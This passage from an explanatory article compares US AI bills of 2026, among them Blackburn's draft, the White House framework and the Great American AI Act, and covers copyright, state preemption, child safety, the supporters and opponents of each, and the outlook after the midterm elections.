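The clearest conflict is over fair use. The White House said it believes training AI on copyrighted material is lawful, and asked Congress not to influence how courts decide the question. Title XV would decide it against developers, and Latham & Watkins expected the White House to resist that title. The framework also asks Congress to consider letting copyright owners bargain collectively, which Blackburn had proposed in December but dropped in March.

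Suppose a scammer uses an AI model to write thousands of letters to defraud pensioners. Under the framework, a state could prosecute the scammer but could not penalize the model's developer for the crime. Under Title VII of the draft, a victim who lost her savings could sue the developer and argue that the misuse was foreseeable. She might well lose, because she would have to show that the model was defective and that the defect was a proximate cause of her loss. The two rules are compatible, since the framework's limit applies only to states, but a White House that wanted to protect developers from state penalties would have little reason to want a new federal lawsuit over the same conduct.

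The draft and the framework disagree about children mostly over whether parents or the law should decide. The framework would accept a parent's statement of a child's age and would leave many choices to parents. Title V bans AI companions for minors even if a parent consents. It also requires every chatbot user to prove their age, while the framework would require checks only on services that minors are likely to use.

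In a narrow sense, the draft follows the framework's advice against a new rulemaking body, because the FTC and the departments of Energy and Labor already exist. However, the framework recommends that national security agencies learn about advanced models partly by consulting developers, while Title VI would have the Energy Department demand the models' weights.

The documents differ widely on whether to preempt state laws such as California's SB 53, which covers the most advanced AI models. The framework would override SB 53 because the law regulates AI development. The order would let the task force challenge it in court. Blackburn's draft would leave it in force.

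Lawyers who compared the texts in March stressed their similarities. Alston & Bird wrote that the draft generally reflects the framework's priorities, with notable differences on copyright, developer liability and Section 230. Preemption is another notable difference. Senator Blackburn's office announced in April that the draft would address the framework's "six key objectives", which she named as children, communities, creators, censorship, innovation and the workforce. She did not count preemption, which is also one of the framework's seven parts.

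### Who supported the whole package

The April announcement listed more than 20 supporters. They fall into a few groups that seldom work together:

- **Copyright owners and creators**, including the Authors Guild, the Motion Picture Association, the RIAA and the National Music Publishers' Association
- **AI safety groups**, including Encode AI, the Alliance for Secure AI, the AI Policy Network and Americans for Responsible Innovation
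- **Child safety and family groups**, including ParentsSOS, Enough Is Enough and the Institute for Family Studies
- **Conservative political groups**, including Concerned Women for America's lobbying arm and the Article III Project

Their statements focused on different issues. David Israelite of the music publishers praised the protection against "fake fair use arguments". Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Network wrote about superintelligence and the Energy Department's tests. Maurine Molak, whose son David died at 16, spoke for ParentsSOS about the Kids Online Safety Act. Jason Frost of Wired Human, a child safety group, blamed Section 230 for nearly three decades of harm to children. Davis liked the draft's resistance to "blue-state speech policing".

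Some of the support was also cautious. The Alliance for Secure AI called several provisions "a strong starting point for bipartisan negotiation". The Motion Picture Association thanked Blackburn for her commitment and said it looked forward to continuing to work with her, but it did not endorse any particular provision. The RIAA wrote that courts had made clear that AI training requires a license, which overstates the law.

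None of the supporters named in the announcement is an AI developer or a social media company. The draft would expose those companies to new lawsuits, take away their Section 230 protection and ban unlicensed training, and in return it would free them from very few state laws.

### Who opposed it, and why the parts divide people differently

The Foundation for American Innovation published the most comprehensive criticism of the draft, mainly objecting to its treatment of copyright and the new lawsuits it would allow. Other opponents criticized only parts of the draft. For example, the Electronic Frontier Foundation focused on age checks and Section 230, and NetChoice and the American Civil Liberties Union focused on the NO FAKES Act.

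People who agree on one title can disagree on another. Record companies and some large technology firms both support the NO FAKES Act because a single removal procedure helps them. They are on opposite sides of Title XV because developers pay the license fees that record companies receive. Supporters of repealing Section 230 also disagree about whether platforms should remove more content or less.

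Combining the parts helps a sponsor because groups that would never have lobbied for one another's bills all had a reason to praise this one. But it also gives opponents of any one part a reason to reject the whole draft. A senator who wanted only the child safety rules would have to defend both the copyright rules and a federal study of the possible nationalization of AI companies. Most of the titles taken from bipartisan bills had a better chance of passing on their own.

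### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and two more House members from each party released a rival discussion draft, the 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It covers much less than Blackburn's draft and overrides more state law.

For three years, it would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, such as a requirement that developers publish a summary of their training data. States could still regulate how people use AI, for example by forbidding employers to use biased hiring tools. Roll Call reports that a document from Trahan's office lists California's law on training data, and part of another California law on watermarks, among those that would be preempted.

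The same document said that California, New York and Illinois laws on advanced models would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the standards. The bill does not distinguish between federalizing a state law and preempting it, and in either case the state could no longer write its own version.

In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. The plans would also have to cover risks from models they use internally. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. This resembles the trade in section 4 of Blackburn's December outline, which she had left out of her March text.

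Two groups that had endorsed Blackburn's draft in April opposed this one because it would preempt state laws. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called overriding state laws a "generational mistake" and said the bill would turn a floor into a ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked its attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Their reaction suggests that the safety groups could support Blackburn's draft largely because it left state laws in place.

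### The June offer

Four days later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House was negotiating a different bargain, in which it would support the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act and age verification in return for the preemption of some state AI laws. Blackburn was leading the talks on the Senate side. Her spokesperson said that the package would not be "blanket pre-emption of all laws regulating AI or child safety". A White House official said only that the White House was talking to people across government and industry.

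The three-year limit belongs to the House bill, though some accounts of that week confuse that bill with Blackburn's plan. Her office described its approach as "subject-matter" preemption, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida. That presumably means barring states entirely from regulating certain subjects and leaving them the others, which fits the list of subjects she gave at a conference on 17 June.

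Each side had something the other needed. The administration had tried for a year to block state AI laws and failed twice, the first time because Blackburn changed sides. Her bills on children and likenesses had broad support but had never become law. Zweifel-Keegan's *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption* adds a personal motive. Blackburn was still running against another member of Congress for the Republican nomination for governor, and Trump had not endorsed either.

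The package was far smaller than the March draft. *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) lists the Senate version of the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act and the App Store Accountability Act, which would make app stores check ages and get parents' consent. Reports of the package did not mention the repeal of Section 230, the copyright rules, the right to sue developers or federal testing. Zweifel-Keegan noted that Blackburn's office could claim it had covered children, creators and communities, but that the description no longer included conservatives.

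The White House seemed to take the plan seriously. In one week, its officials met with conservative and anti-abuse groups and, separately, with industry representatives who reportedly included Apple, Meta, Google and xAI.

### Why the trade stalled

Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) described three main obstacles facing the talks as of 24 June. Children's safety groups didn't want to give up state laws, often the only laws they had won. White House officials disagreed about how much state law to override. And the House had written its own version of the Kids Online Safety Act without the duty of care.

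Blackburn would not give up the duty of care, and she thanked the White House, which she said had "signaled its support" for it. If her account is right, the administration had shifted somewhat toward her position since March, when the framework warned Congress against "open-ended liability" in rules on children.

Critics of preemption objected to the deal, but so did some free-market groups that disliked state AI laws. The James Madison Institute urged the administration to abandon it because it thought the child safety and likeness bills would restrict online speech. It called preemption on those terms a "Pyrrhic victory".

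Party leaders were interested but in no hurry. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, warned that many senators worried about infringing on states' rights. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, supported action on AI but saw little time for it on the calendar. Chuck Grassley and Dick Durbin, who led the Senate Judiciary Committee, were trying to attach separate bills on explicit deepfakes and child sexual abuse material to the annual defense bill.

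### Cruz and the September draft

Ted Cruz mattered to any deal because he chaired the Commerce Committee. When Blackburn released her draft in March, Axios reported that his position was unclear. Zweifel-Keegan wrote that her withdrawal from their 2025 compromise had badly damaged their relationship.

In September 2025 Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal rules and is clearly related to the framework's fifth part. In 2026 he introduced the CHATBOT Act with John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and the Democrats Brian Schatz and Adam Schiff. His committee had already approved another of his bills, the Kids Off Social Media Act. He also promised in May that the Senate would pass the Kids Online Safety Act again, and his committee approved it in August. He and Blackburn wanted similar things in these areas, but in September he objected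 to the NO FAKES Act on the Senate floor, blocking half of what she had asked the White House for.

A new Senate proposal became public that same month. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models, and an override of state AI laws. The proposal went further than Blackburn's March text on all three points. The combination makes political sense, since stronger federal rules are the most obvious thing to offer people asked to give up state ones.

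By then, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Two weeks later, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) concluded that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterm elections was a weak one on electricity costs.

### What became of the March draft

It is unclear whether Blackburn ever formally introduced the draft or published a revised text. In April her office still called it a discussion draft. In mid-June she said a new version could appear within days, and Mitchell reported that she would soon introduce the deal with the White House as a bill. A week later the deal was still under negotiation. The parts known to have advanced after that did so as separate bills with their own names and sponsors.

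The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses. A member of the next Congress would have to introduce the draft again, or any bill in it that hasn't passed.

That person is unlikely to be Blackburn. On 3 November she won the election for governor of Tennessee with 45.5% of the vote. Jerri Green, a Democratic member of the Memphis City Council, had 43% and the independent David Hatley 9.3%, according to Skinner (2026), in *Marsha Blackburn Senate exit*. News organizations had called the previous two decades' races within an hour of the polls closing, according to Bacallao (2026), in *Blackburn pivots to affordability after surviving blue wave as Tennessee governor-elect*. The Associated Press called this one after midnight, in *Republican Marsha Blackburn wins election for governor in Tennessee* (2026).

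Blackburn must resign from the Senate to take office as governor. Motycka writes in *The Quiet Race to Be Blackburn's Senate Replacement* that she is expected to do so moments before her inauguration on 16 January 2027. She would then have about two weeks in the new Congress, enough to introduce a bill but not to pass one. Depending on exactly when she resigns, either she or the outgoing governor, Bill Lee, will appoint her Senate successor, who will serve until the November 2028 election. As governor she will sign or veto Tennessee's own AI laws, so she will have a practical interest in how far Congress lets states regulate AI.

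### The parts under a Democratic Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the same election and take control in January. They still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. The result therefore changes which parts of the draft get a hearing but doesn't guarantee that any of them will pass.

The provisions on children and likenesses are in the best position to pass. The Kids Online Safety Act and the NO FAKES Act have sponsors from both parties, and a Republican House stopped the Kids Online Safety Act in 2024. Richard Blumenthal, that bill's Democratic sponsor, remains in the Senate. The new Senate would have to start the process again for both bills.

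Liability and testing both have support among Democrats, and Josh Hawley can be the Republican sponsor. In October a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers, as Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports. On the same day, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee and the person most likely to replace Cruz as its chair, published a plan on catastrophic risks. By December, Democrats had moved on to testing bills stronger than Title VI.

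The Section 230 repeal in Title III copies a bill that ten senators introduced, and the Senate is losing three of them. Blackburn is leaving, Durbin did not run again, and Amy Klobuchar won the election for governor of Minnesota.

Title XV, on copyright, has determined supporters among authors, musicians and publishers, but the administration has told Congress and a federal court that it disagrees with them. To become law, a bill like it would need Trump to change his mind or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

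Titles VIII and XVI, on political bias, have the weakest prospects. Neither is named after a bipartisan bill, and Democrats have little reason to take up audits designed around conservatives' complaints. Even if these titles fail, the July 2025 order on government purchases will stay in force as long as Trump wants it to.

Broad preemption of state laws will be harder to pass, and Trahan's change of position is good evidence of that. In June she was willing to suspend state laws on AI development for three years. The revised bill she was promoting by December would leave stronger state laws in place. The White House can still ask for preemption in return for a signature, as it did in June, but it would now have to bargain with committee chairs from the party that most opposed the idea.
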